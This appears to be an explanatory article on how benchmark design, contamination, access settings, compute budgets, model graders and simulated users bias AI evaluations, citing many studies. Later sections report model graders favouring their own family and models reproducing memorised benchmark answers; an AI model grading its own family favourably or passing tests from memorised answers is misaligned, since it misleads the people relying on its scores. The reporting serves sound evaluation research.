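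A less extreme example includes both chance and real difficulty. Model A solves half of the candidate tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, so it averages 60%. The designers run it once on every task and keep what it fails. That leaves 10% of the easy half and 70% of the hard half, or 40% of all the tasks, and one in eight of those comes from the easy half. When A attempts the remaining tasks again, its expected score is

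$$\tfrac{1}{8}\times 0.9 + \tfrac{7}{8}\times 0.3 = 0.375.$$

A's score has risen from 0% to 37.5% without any improvement in the model. Model B also averages 60%, but its strengths are unrelated to A's. For B, the remaining tasks are no harder than the ones the designers removed, so it still scores 60%. Two equally able models are now 22.5 points apart because the designers filtered with A rather than B.

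The same calculation works for any mixture of tasks. Let $p$ be A's chance of passing a task and $q$ be B's, with averages $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ over all the candidates. After the filter, the expected scores are

$$\text{A: } \mu_A - \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{1-\mu_A}, \qquad \text{B: } \mu_B - \frac{\text{Cov}(p,q)}{1-\mu_A}.$$

If A has the same 60% chance on every task, the variance is zero and A scores 60% on the next run. The rise from 0% is then entirely false progress, but there is no bias. If A always passes 60% of the tasks and always fails the others, it scores 0% again, so there is no false progress, but the bias against A is as large as it can be. Most real benchmarks fall between these two cases and have some false progress and some bias.

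The covariance shows which other models lose points. A model that tends to fail the same tasks as A, perhaps because the same company trained it on similar data, loses almost as many points as A, while a model whose strengths are unrelated to A's loses none.

Filtering in the other direction favours the filter model. Designers sometimes keep only tasks that a model has solved, because this shows that the tasks are possible. In the example, A would then score 75% on a fresh run and B still 60%. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes a set of physics problems that kept only those GPT-5 could solve, and warns that such a filter probably favours GPT-5's model family. (The set was for training, where this matters less.)

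### How large the effects are in practice

*Beat the AI* (2020) measured false progress in an experiment on reading comprehension. People wrote questions about short texts while a model tried to answer them, and the researchers kept only the questions it got wrong, so the model scored 0% on them. The researchers then retrained the same model ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. Retrained copies of one model, BERT, averaged 19.7% on the questions BERT had originally got wrong, and copies of two other models averaged 10.7% and 15.7% on theirs. A new model that scored 15% on such a benchmark might therefore look like a breakthrough, even though retraining an old model could produce the same score.

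*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of 2,500 expert questions, shows a smaller effect. Contributors had to test each question on several models before submitting it. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, and all but one had to get a multiple-choice question wrong. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this test and went to human reviewers. On the final set, the models used for this test scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1). Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to randomness in the models' answers and warn that small rises near zero are weak evidence of progress.

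These scores don't show whether the filter also created a bias, because the models not used in it differ in ability. Grok 2 scored 3.0% and o3-mini 13.4%, though o3-mini's score covers only text questions. Measuring the bias requires applying many filters to the same tasks.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran that experiment with 18 models and four sets of language questions. For each filter model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions, removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated this until few were left to remove. They then tested all 18 models on what remained. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same base model, and none ever rose. (The exceptions were the weakest models, which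 had nowhere to fall.)

The rest of the ranking became unstable too. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest filter, where guessing would give about 33%. With all 18 models in such a narrow range, a few questions could change the order, so the benchmark ranked models less reliably even though the filter had created a lot of headroom.

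Today's designers more often use a panel of several models, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, explains why being on the panel can't help a model. Suppose designers test four models, including model A, and keep a task if fewer than two of them pass it. A's result affects the decision only when exactly one of the other three passes. The task is then kept if A fails and removed if A passes, so every task that A's result decides counts against A.

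Li proves that when a panel of models votes on which tasks to keep, a member never scores higher than it would if an outside model had voted in its place, as long as the designers score the same answers that they used to determine its vote. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, panel members were still at a disadvantage when the prompt format changed. When models from one family held half the seats, that family's other models also scored slightly lower than they did with a more varied panel.

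A panel of models helped select the questions in MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark, and descendants of Llama 2 had half the votes. The unusual changes in the ranking were mainly among models from that family and models that scored little better than guessing. Li did not establish any reversal in rank between panel models and unrelated models. So the bias against panel members is real, but a varied panel probably won't reverse a large gap between two strong models, though it might reverse a gap of a point or two.

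### Faulty tasks pass the filter

Models usually fail a task with a wrong answer key, so a filter that keeps failures keeps nearly all such tasks. If a share $f$ of the candidates is faulty in this way and the filter model passes a share $\mu$ of the sound ones, the faulty share after filtering is

$$\frac{f}{f + (1-f)(1-\mu)}.$$

Keeping only the tasks that a model fails raises the share of faulty tasks in the benchmark. If 5% of the candidate tasks are faulty, and the model fails all of those but passes 60% of the sound ones, then 12% of the benchmark will be faulty. If the model passes 90% of the sound ones, 34% will be. The problem therefore gets worse as models improve, unless the designers also get better at finding faults.

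The experiments fit this prediction. In two of Phang and colleagues' datasets, five people had labelled each question, and the stronger the filter model, the less they agreed about the questions that remained. In *Beat the AI*, at least one of three other people gave the question writer's answer for 88% of questions with the weakest filter model and 83% with the strongest. Some of these questions may be hard for people too, but a benchmark with a single correct answer per question counts ambiguous questions as difficult ones.

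Humanity's Last Exam has the same problem. Its reviewers did not have to check a solution if that would take more than five minutes, and Phan and colleagues later estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the explanation of the answer, which doesn't affect scores. But on questions where the question or answer was corrected, models gained 30 to 40 percentage points, with GPT-5.2 rising from 14% to 52%. Nobody knows how many of the rejected questions were faulty, so these figures can't show how much the filter contributed.

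The corrections changed the overall ranking little. The seven models for which Zhai and colleagues list full results stayed in almost the same order, and each gained between 8 and 12 points. Faulty tasks that models of all kinds fail mostly reduce a benchmark's headroom, and they produce bias only if some models happen to give the key's wrong answer more often than others.

A more recent audit found an even larger gap. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists checked part of a benchmark, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged over 87% on the questions they kept, compared with a reported 32% on the whole benchmark. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because nobody has corrected the full set, but the low score is clearly a poor measure of how hard the physics is.

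A filter can also narrow what a benchmark covers. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) points out that filtering can remove all the tasks that need a skill the filter model already has, even if the skill is essential to the job. A benchmark of office work might then contain unusual tax cases but no ordinary invoices, and an agent that got worse at invoices would lose no points.

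### What the remedies cost

The proposed remedies fix different parts of the problem. The table applies several filters to the earlier example and adds a third model, C. Like A, B scores 90% on one half of the tasks and 30% on the other. C also averages 60%, but its strengths are unrelated to those of A and B. All scores in the table come from fresh runs after filtering.

| Designers keep a task if | Candidates kept | A | B | C |
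|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no filter) | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A fails one run | 40% | 37.5% | 60% | 60% |
| A fails three runs out of three | 17% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| A fails at least one run out of three | 62% | 43% | 60% | 60% |
| A and B each fail one run | 16% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 60% |

Repeated runs remove lucky and unlucky results, but keeping only the tasks that A fails every time increases the bias against A from 22.5 to 30 points. To end up with 200 tasks, the designers also need about 1,160 candidates instead of 500, and about 1,900 runs instead of 500, even if they stop testing a task as soon as A passes it. At the $2 a run that Kapoor and colleagues paid, those runs cost only about $3,800. At $1,000 a run they cost $1.9 million, not counting the cost of writing the extra tasks. It is better to use repeated runs to remove only the tasks that A passes every time, which reduces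 the bias to 17 points and keeps more than half of the candidates.

Adding models from other makers treats A and B equally, but C then has an advantage over both. A new model is always in C's position, because it did not exist when the designers chose the tasks, so it will look like a bigger improvement than it is. Phang and colleagues also suggest a mixed panel, but note that it costs much more to run and would still select ambiguous questions.

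People can set the difficulty instead, for example by choosing tasks that take an expert at least a day. This method doesn't depend on any model's chance failures or weaknesses, but it requires expensive expert time. Designers also have to keep most tasks that turn out to be trivial for models, because removing everything that one model passes would again select tasks by that model's failures.

Designers can get an accurate launch score by testing models on a fresh sample of tasks. They use one batch to find out which kinds of task are hard, then write or draw a second batch of those kinds and keep every task in it, however the models score. Li and colleagues' AutoBencher works roughly this way. It searches for topics on which one strong model does badly, then generates a larger new set of questions on the chosen topic. For agent tasks that take experts days to write, a second batch could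 double the cost. A second batch also doesn't remove the bias from choosing topics with one model, because they may be weak points of that model in particular. If a second batch is too expensive, designers should at least rerun the filter models on the tasks they kept and publish that result instead of the zero produced by filtering.

For a benchmark that ranks models, the best compromise is probably to let people choose the kinds of task, remove only tasks that models from several makers pass every time, and take every published score from new runs. The launch score will be higher than with stricter filtering and will attract less attention. Goel usefully suggests testing any filter by explaining what makes the remaining tasks harder than the removed ones. If the reason isn't that they require more of the ability the benchmark is named for, later gains probably won't reflect that ability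 either.

### Contamination

Contamination favours models that have seen the tasks. If two models can each solve half of a benchmark's tasks, and one has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of the benchmark, it scores 60% while the other scores 50%. Filtering tasks with a model can make this bias worse, because it removes the tasks whose answers that model has memorised but leaves those that only other models have memorised.

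SWE-bench Verified was particularly exposed to contamination because its bug reports and repairs come from public projects that AI companies use as training data. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models' limitations caused the remaining failures.

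The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one test tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the task description, so any repair without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description, such as fixes for two extra bugs that the original programmer had fixed at the same time. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

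That makes 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, even if all the tasks that OpenAI didn't audit are sound. If no legitimate repair can pass any of the 82, the effective ceiling is at most 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Making a harder version of SWE-bench Verified by keeping only the 138 tasks that gave o3 trouble would have concentrated these faults, leaving a benchmark in which most tasks were broken.

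OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't mention. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the release notes of a later version of the software.

OpenAI then tested systematically for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the description, correct repair and tests for each task, and had it spend up to 15 turns trying to get another model to reveal what it knew. A third model rated how much the tested model revealed, and a fourth checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. GPT-5.2 reproduced one exact repair from a fragment of the bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and repair when given only the task's identification number.

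These examples show that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how many points each model gained from it, because OpenAI published its strongest examples and didn't publish how many tasks were contaminated. The ranking could therefore be biased towards any of the three, or hardly biased at all.

Faulty tests increase the advantage that models gain from contamination. If the tests check a requirement that the task doesn't state, an able programmer who has never seen the task will fail, while a model that has memorised the original fix can pass. OpenAI found evidence that models which had seen the problems were more likely to succeed for this reason. Correcting the tests would therefore reduce this advantage, even if the tasks remained in the training data.

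OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the same search had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a new audit in which an automated review found 200 faulty tasks and human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

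A score of 80.3% is surprisingly high for such a benchmark. The engineers thought that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that let incomplete repairs pass. Almost 25% of the tasks have other faults, which mostly make a pass harder. If those tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 75%. Either models can often guess the unstated requirements or they know some of them from training, but OpenAI doesn't say which.

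### Private, new and replaced tasks

Both benchmarks reused work that programmers had already published. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models. New tasks can't be in the training data of existing models, and their authors can write descriptions and tests that match each other. However, new tasks are expensive. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, an average of $200 for each question in the final set, and many contributors also worked for co-authorship. An agent task also needs a working environment and a grader. If the designers publish the tasks, the next models that companies train may be trained on them.

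Keeping the tasks private protects them for longer. OpenAI cites its own GDPval as an example, in which experts write tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the results, but says that this takes a lot of resources. ARC-AGI also uses private sets, described in a later section. Testing a model on its maker's servers still means sending the tasks to the maker, which has to promise not to keep or use them. Outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps that promise.

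A private set can also help detect contamination in a public one. Humanity's Last Exam keeps one for this purpose. If a model does much better on public questions than on equally hard private ones, it has probably seen some of the public ones. The private set has to be fairly large, though. With 500 public and 100 private tasks and scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points, so the comparison would usually miss contamination that raises the public score by less than ten points.

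Replacing tasks regularly limits the damage from any leak and gives designers a chance to correct faults. Phan and colleagues plan a version called HLE-Rolling that they will keep updating. However, replacing tasks makes scores harder to compare over time. If each edition has 200 new tasks and a model scores about 50%, its results on two editions can easily differ by five points by chance, and one edition may also be harder. Designers can correct for differences in difficulty by running some older models on every new edition, as long as their makers still offer them.

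Private tasks also undermine the main advantage of a simple shared setup, which is that anyone can run it and check the result. Without the tasks, outsiders with the same harness, model and budget can't reproduce the score or look for broken tests. Researchers found the faults in Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified because they could read the questions and answers. A private benchmark with as many faults could go on producing official scores for years.

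Designers can recover part of this advantage by keeping the test tasks private but publishing the harness, the environment software, the grading code and a few sample tasks, so that developers can check that their agents run properly before the official test. *APEX-Accounting* has a public set of ten tasks for development. The benchmark's owner then has to run every submitted agent on the private tasks, which costs money and makes the scores depend on the owner's competence and neutrality. An independent auditor with access to the private tasks can check for faults while the set is in use. When the owner replaces a set, it can publish the old one with the full records of the runs so that others can check the scores.

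## Making access, budget and grading fair to every system

The way evaluators run a benchmark can favour some systems even if its tasks don't. Models run on different companies' servers, use different amounts of text, time and money, and are often graded by another model. Using the same setting for every model can still be unfair, because it can suit one model and handicap another.

The most direct check is to change one setting, leave everything else alone and run all the models again. If models A and B score $A_1$ and $B_1$ with the old setting and $A_2$ and $B_2$ with the new one, the change has shifted the comparison between them by

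$$(A_2 - A_1) - (B_2 - B_1).$$

The shift is zero if both models gain the same amount, however large. With separate runs on $n$ tasks and scores near 50%, the shift's standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 7 points for 200 tasks. Two models with close scores can therefore swap places by chance, so a swap between them doesn't prove that the setting is biased.

### Prompts, interfaces and hosts

In December 2025, Epoch AI examined how much a score depends on how evaluators access a model. Popular testing programs word the same questions differently, and their default temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, ranges from 0 to 1. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's gpt-oss with several combinations of prompt and temperature on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few questions.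 Prompts for agents also describe tools and rules, so changing them can have a much larger effect.

The programming interface, or API, is the format in which a harness sends requests to a model and receives replies. Many companies accept OpenAI's Chat Completions format, so evaluators can test dozens of models with the same code. But some features aren't available through that format. Anthropic supports only some of its features there, and OpenAI reports up to 3% better results on SWE-bench Verified with its newer Responses interface.

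The largest difference that Epoch AI cites is a 23-point gap on τ-bench, reported by the Chinese company MiniMax for its model M2. The original post by MiniMax (2025) gives the scores as 87 and 64 on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and explains where the gap comes from. M2 reasons between tool calls and relies on that reasoning later. The standard Chat Completions format has no way to send earlier reasoning back to the model, so M2 has to continue without its own plans and conclusions. MiniMax compared keeping the reasoning with discarding it on five benchmarks:

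| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning discarded |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 |

The gap on SWE-bench Verified could easily be due to chance, but the gap on τ²-bench is about four standard errors, even if MiniMax ran only the 114 tasks of a single domain. All these figures come from the model's maker, which used them to recommend its own interface. MiniMax's later technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), again found consistent gains from keeping the reasoning.

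Sending every model the same Chat Completions requests would have put M2 at a disadvantage against any model that depends less on its earlier reasoning. In a fair evaluation, each model gets back whatever its maker designed it to receive, even if this takes different code for different models. MiniMax now offers a version of the OpenAI format with an extra field for the reasoning, so evaluators need to check the actual requests, not just the name of the interface, to see whether the reasoning is included.

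Hosting is a problem mainly for open-weight models, because many companies sell access to the same model. Epoch AI found that the host affected GPQA-Diamond scores for every open-weight model it tested. The causes included requests refused because of rate limits, empty or incomplete answers, and answers cut off at a lower limit than the host advertised. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for some questions, and some hosts don't allow that many. The reasoning-effort setting never reached Amazon's Bedrock service through the intermediary OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

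Epoch AI deliberately counted these errors as wrong answers after up to three retries, so its results show how bad hosting can get. It normally removes the errors before calculating its published scores. An evaluator who doesn't will penalise agents far more than models that answer single questions. If 1% of requests fail at random and the harness never retries, an agent that makes 50 requests has a 39% chance of at least one failure. With one retry per request, the chance falls to 0.5%. But retries don't help if a host always cuts off long answers.

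Hosting bugs affect new models most. Hosts ran the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. The bugs usually disappear over time, but evaluators want to publish scores in the first week, so a model's launch score can be too low for reasons its maker can't control. A closed model running on its maker's own servers avoids most of these bugs.

A host can also change the model itself. When Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, they found that some companies replaced a model's weights without notice, or served versions with different quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory) under the same name. Evaluators should first try to reproduce a score the maker has published, and should record the host, the date and the exact version. The maker's own service is the natural reference, but Epoch AI notes that it often gives weaker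 guarantees about data security, which matters if the tasks are private.

To test for bias in access, evaluators can run a sample of tasks through the common interface and again through each maker's recommended one. They can also run the sample on two hosts for every open-weight model. If switching raises one model's score by 20 points and the others' by two, the common setup was unfair to that model. Evaluators also need to apply the same rule for errors to every system. They should restart a run that the host interrupted, but if a model repeats itself until it reaches the token limit, the model is usually at fault.

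### Four kinds of equal budget

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Agents That Matter* that accuracy can be misleading when cost isn't reported. They reran three published coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with much simpler strategies. One strategy, called warming, asked GPT-4 again up to five times if its program failed the example tests, with slightly more randomness each time. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the best agent's. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times as much.

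Researchers had credited such agents' success to planning and reflection, but none of the papers had tested simple retries of this kind. An agent can climb a leaderboard just by making more attempts. The accuracy of AlphaCode, an earlier programming system, rose from almost 0% to over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem and to over 30% with a million. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommended plotting accuracy against cost, so that readers can see which agents are most accurate at a given cost. According to the post *New paper*, such plots became increasingly common within two months of when these results were first published.

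Evaluators who want to control for cost still have to decide which cost to make equal. Suppose three agents attempt the same kind of task, and a test tells them whether an attempt has succeeded:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Tokens per attempt | 600,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Time per attempt | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
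| Price per attempt | $6 | $6 | $2 |

An agent that can afford $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Under four different budgets, the results are:

| Each agent gets | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% | 40% | 30% | A, B, C |
| 600,000 tokens | 60% | 78% | 51% | B, A, C |
| One hour | 60% | 64% | 88% | C, B, A |
| $6 | 60% | 40% | 66% | C, A, B |

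Each of the four budgets is equal across systems in some sense, but each produces a different ranking. The size of a budget matters too, since with 300,000 tokens A couldn't finish a single attempt and would score zero.

Giving every system the same number of attempts favours those that do a lot of work in each attempt, while giving them the same amount of time partly measures how fast the host's servers respond. Kapoor and colleagues left response times off their leaderboard because they had run hundreds of agents at once, and the resulting rate limits would have made the times unrepresentative.

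Token limits can also favour some systems, because companies divide text into tokens differently and a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. The effect of a limit also depends on which tokens it counts, because a harness normally sends the whole record of the run with every request. If an agent takes 100 steps that each add 2,000 tokens to the record, the model processes about 10 million tokens in total. An agent that adds the same text in 50 longer steps uses about 5 million. A limit on total tokens therefore penalises working in small steps, while a limit on output tokens would treat these two agents the same.

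Buyers care about cost in dollars, but prices change. Kapoor and colleagues report that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. On their leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 had one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and tokens on three of eight benchmarks, but one of the best between accuracy and dollars on only one. In their 2024 paper, they argue that researchers comparing models should avoid dollars, partly because large companies can offer lower prices for reasons unrelated to the model. Evaluations meant for buyers should report dollars, along with input and output tokens so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices.

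Settings such as "high" reasoning effort don't make budgets equal either, because each company decides what its labels mean. The software on Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard gave Anthropic's models 4,096 reasoning tokens at "high", while OpenAI didn't disclose its figure. The setting can also change which model ranks first. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specification design, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 0.447 at maximum effort, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 0.420. At high effort, Opus 5.5 scored only 0.274 but cost a tenth as much.

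### How a tight budget lowers the ceiling

If a task needs 10 million tokens and the limit is 2 million, every model fails it. Two models that differ only in their ability to do such tasks then get the same score, so the limit lowers the benchmark's ceiling.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much ability the usual limits hide. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual, with five runs per task, and let them submit answers repeatedly. The gains, averaged over the models, varied a lot:

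| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Larger limit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

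The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Gains on the two programming benchmarks were small, but the usual limits there are already generous, so budgets may still matter. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which draws on the same experiments, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on those two benchmarks by about 25%.

Part of the gain came from extra guesses. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced the right answer with a wrong one, so a larger budget could never lower a score. On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first added 9.3 points when the models got no feedback and 25.2 points when the software marked each submission right or wrong. Few users could give that feedback on a question whose answer they don't know. Evaluators therefore have to treat the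 number of submissions and the feedback as part of the budget and make both equal for every system.

The effect is larger on long tasks. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Newer models gained more than older ones, so a tight limit is biased against them and makes progress look slower. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger limit.

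AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises with the time a person needs for it, roughly as $\text{time}^{0.7}$ to $\text{time}^{1.0}$. A designer who makes the tasks ten times as long should therefore raise the token limit by a factor of five to ten. Otherwise, scores on the new tasks may only reflect the token limit.

More tokens don't always help. In 21 of 36 comparisons on Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard, more reasoning effort left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that train other models. When the agents trained a model for school arithmetic, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget. On harder competition mathematics, 14 million additional tokens produced one more correct answer, which could be luck. With a larger budget, these agents refined their approach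 but rarely found a better one.

Designers can find a suitable token limit without running the benchmark at many different budgets. McFadyen and colleagues ran each agent once with a large budget and recorded how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. The share of runs that had succeeded by 1 million tokens, for example, estimates the score with a 1-million limit. The estimate can be wrong if the agent knows its budget, since it might work differently with a smaller one. They treat the curve of score against tokens as nearly flat if, at its current rate of growth, using ten times the tokens would add less than one point. This is a strict threshold, equivalent to less than 0.3 points from the last doubling, and two late successes in 500 runs would exceed it. All six models were still above the threshold on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens.

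Evaluators can use the same records for most of the test for bias, ranking the systems at half the limit, the full limit and twice the limit, and then again by money and time. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), raising the reasoning budget from low to high increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on 161 tasks from 32.3% to 55.9%, but GPT-5.4's only from 57.8% to 60.2%. GPT-5.4's lead shrank from 25.5 points to 4.3. A model that scored 45% at both settings would have ranked above Gemini at the low budget and below it at the high one. If the order depends on the budget, plotting each model's score against budget represents the results more accurately than a single ranking.

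### Models that grade their own family

When a program can't grade the work, a language model usually does, and it often comes from the same company as one of the systems being compared.

A grader may give its own model the highest score because that model did the best work, so the score alone isn't evidence of bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the grader's score for its own answers with a separate, more trustworthy judgement of the same answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text follows a formatting rule. Even with these precise yes-or-no criteria, some graders were over 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as passed when the answer was their own.

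Suppose two agents each meet half the criteria, and the first runs on the same model as the grader. If the grader wrongly passes 15% of the first agent's failures but only 10% of the second's, the first agent scores 2.5 points higher. On HealthBench, where the criteria require medical judgement, Pombal and colleagues found that graders' bias toward their own model changed scores by up to 10 points.

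Two other recent studies also found that models favour their own work or their own family's. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answers 1.22 positions higher on average than the other graders did. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had four models grade agents that handled customer complaints, and every grader favoured its own family most, with GPT-5 showing the weakest preference. Both studies compare graders with each other, so they can't rule out that a grader correctly credits merits in its own family's work that the others miss.

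*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) is the most useful study for benchmark designers because it compares graders with actual outcomes. It covers 25 agents, built from 14 models by six makers, on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, where a program checks the database after each conversation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 graded the same conversations on a seven-point scale. Opus gave higher scores overall, but the difference was 0.75 points larger for agents based on Claude. This figure alone can't show which grader was biased, because the gap would be the same whether Opus favoured Claude agents or GPT-5.5 marked them down.

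Even so, Opus's ranking of the 25 agents closely matched their ranking by outcomes, with a correlation of 0.94. But among pairs of agents whose success rates differed by less than ten points, Opus preferred the less successful agent in 31%, compared with under 1% of pairs that were further apart. GPT-5.5 made this mistake in 39% of the close pairs, so choosing a grader from another company wouldn't have solved the problem.

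Averaging the scores of four graders didn't help either. It gave the wrong order for 27 of 87 close pairs, the same number as the best single grader, because the graders tended to make the same mistakes. Refusing to rank two agents when the difference in their grades was within the noise halved the error rate to 14.8% for the remaining pairs.

### What to do about graders

An outcome test is the best remedy where one is possible, because a database check isn't biased toward any company's system. Many open-ended tasks also have parts that a program can check, such as whether the figures in a report match the source data, which leaves less for a model to grade.

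For the rest, several graders from different makers are better than one. Pombal and colleagues found that this reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. If three companies each supply a grader that scores that company's model 0.75 points too high, averaging the three graders still gives each of those models an extra 0.25 points, while a fourth company's model gets no extra points.

Excluding each grader from judging its own model family can replace self-preference with another bias, because some graders are stricter than others. In Bodhwani and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 graded about 0.8 points lower than Opus. If GPT-5.5 alone graded Claude and Opus alone graded OpenAI's models, Claude would lose about as much from the stricter grader as it had gained from self-preference. To avoid this, evaluators have to adjust the graders' scores to a common scale first, or use graders from a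 company with no system in the comparison.

People can check a sample of the grades, but they need to see the record of the agent's actions and the final state of the environment, without the name of the system. Bodhwani and colleagues asked three people to rate 150 conversations without knowing which agent had produced them or whether the task had succeeded. In 57.5% of the conversations they found satisfactory, the agent had failed the customer's task. The failure rate in the whole sample was 57.3%, so their satisfaction was practically unrelated to success. A reviewer who sees only a polite conversation can't tell whether the customer's refund arrived.

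Reviewing a small sample of runs can reveal a broken grader but not a moderate bias toward one system. If a grader wrongly passes 10% of one system's failures and 5% of another's, reviewers need to check about 220 failed runs from each system for the difference to reach two standard errors.

Benchmark designers can test for grader bias by grading the same saved runs again with a model from another company. This adds little expense because no agent has to repeat its work. If a system ranks higher whenever its own maker supplies the grader, the published score should come from other graders or from outcome tests. If only systems with close scores swap ranks, the leaderboard should show them as tied.

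### Simulated users

In τ-bench and its successors, a second model plays the customer. This model can affect the score even when a program does the grading, because its replies determine what information the agent gets and when. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. Across the seven customer models tested, the agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%.

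The most common mistake was giving away information too early. One simulated customer opened the conversation with a name and phone number, although the instructions were to wait until the agent asked. This hardly changed the success rate, but it left the agent with less to do, and in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average.

Real customers are less helpful than simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. An agent that is good at questioning reluctant customers therefore has little chance to show it in tests with simulated users.

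A weak simulator can also make a task impossible. In *OccuBench* (2026), a model simulates the agent's whole environment. In one task, GPT-5.2, as the simulator, left the required database specialist out of a staff list. Claude Opus 4.6, as the agent, failed because it could only assign the person it had been shown. Evaluators who change the simulator have to check again that every task is solvable.

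Changing the simulated user seems to affect rankings less than scores. *Rufus-Air* (2026) tested four models on τ²-bench with three simulated customers. One model's retail score rose from 57.0% to 80.7%, but the ranking of all four models on the telecom tasks stayed the same. When Bodhwani and colleagues replaced a simulated customer from Anthropic with one from OpenAI, the correlation between the grader's ranking and the outcomes fell only from 0.94 to 0.93.

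The risk is greater if the simulated user also supplies the score. In *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models respond to people's emotions, simulators based on Qwen and DeepSeek each gave its own model a higher score. Their rankings correlated fairly well with those from human volunteers (0.82 and 0.70) when each simulator's own model was excluded.

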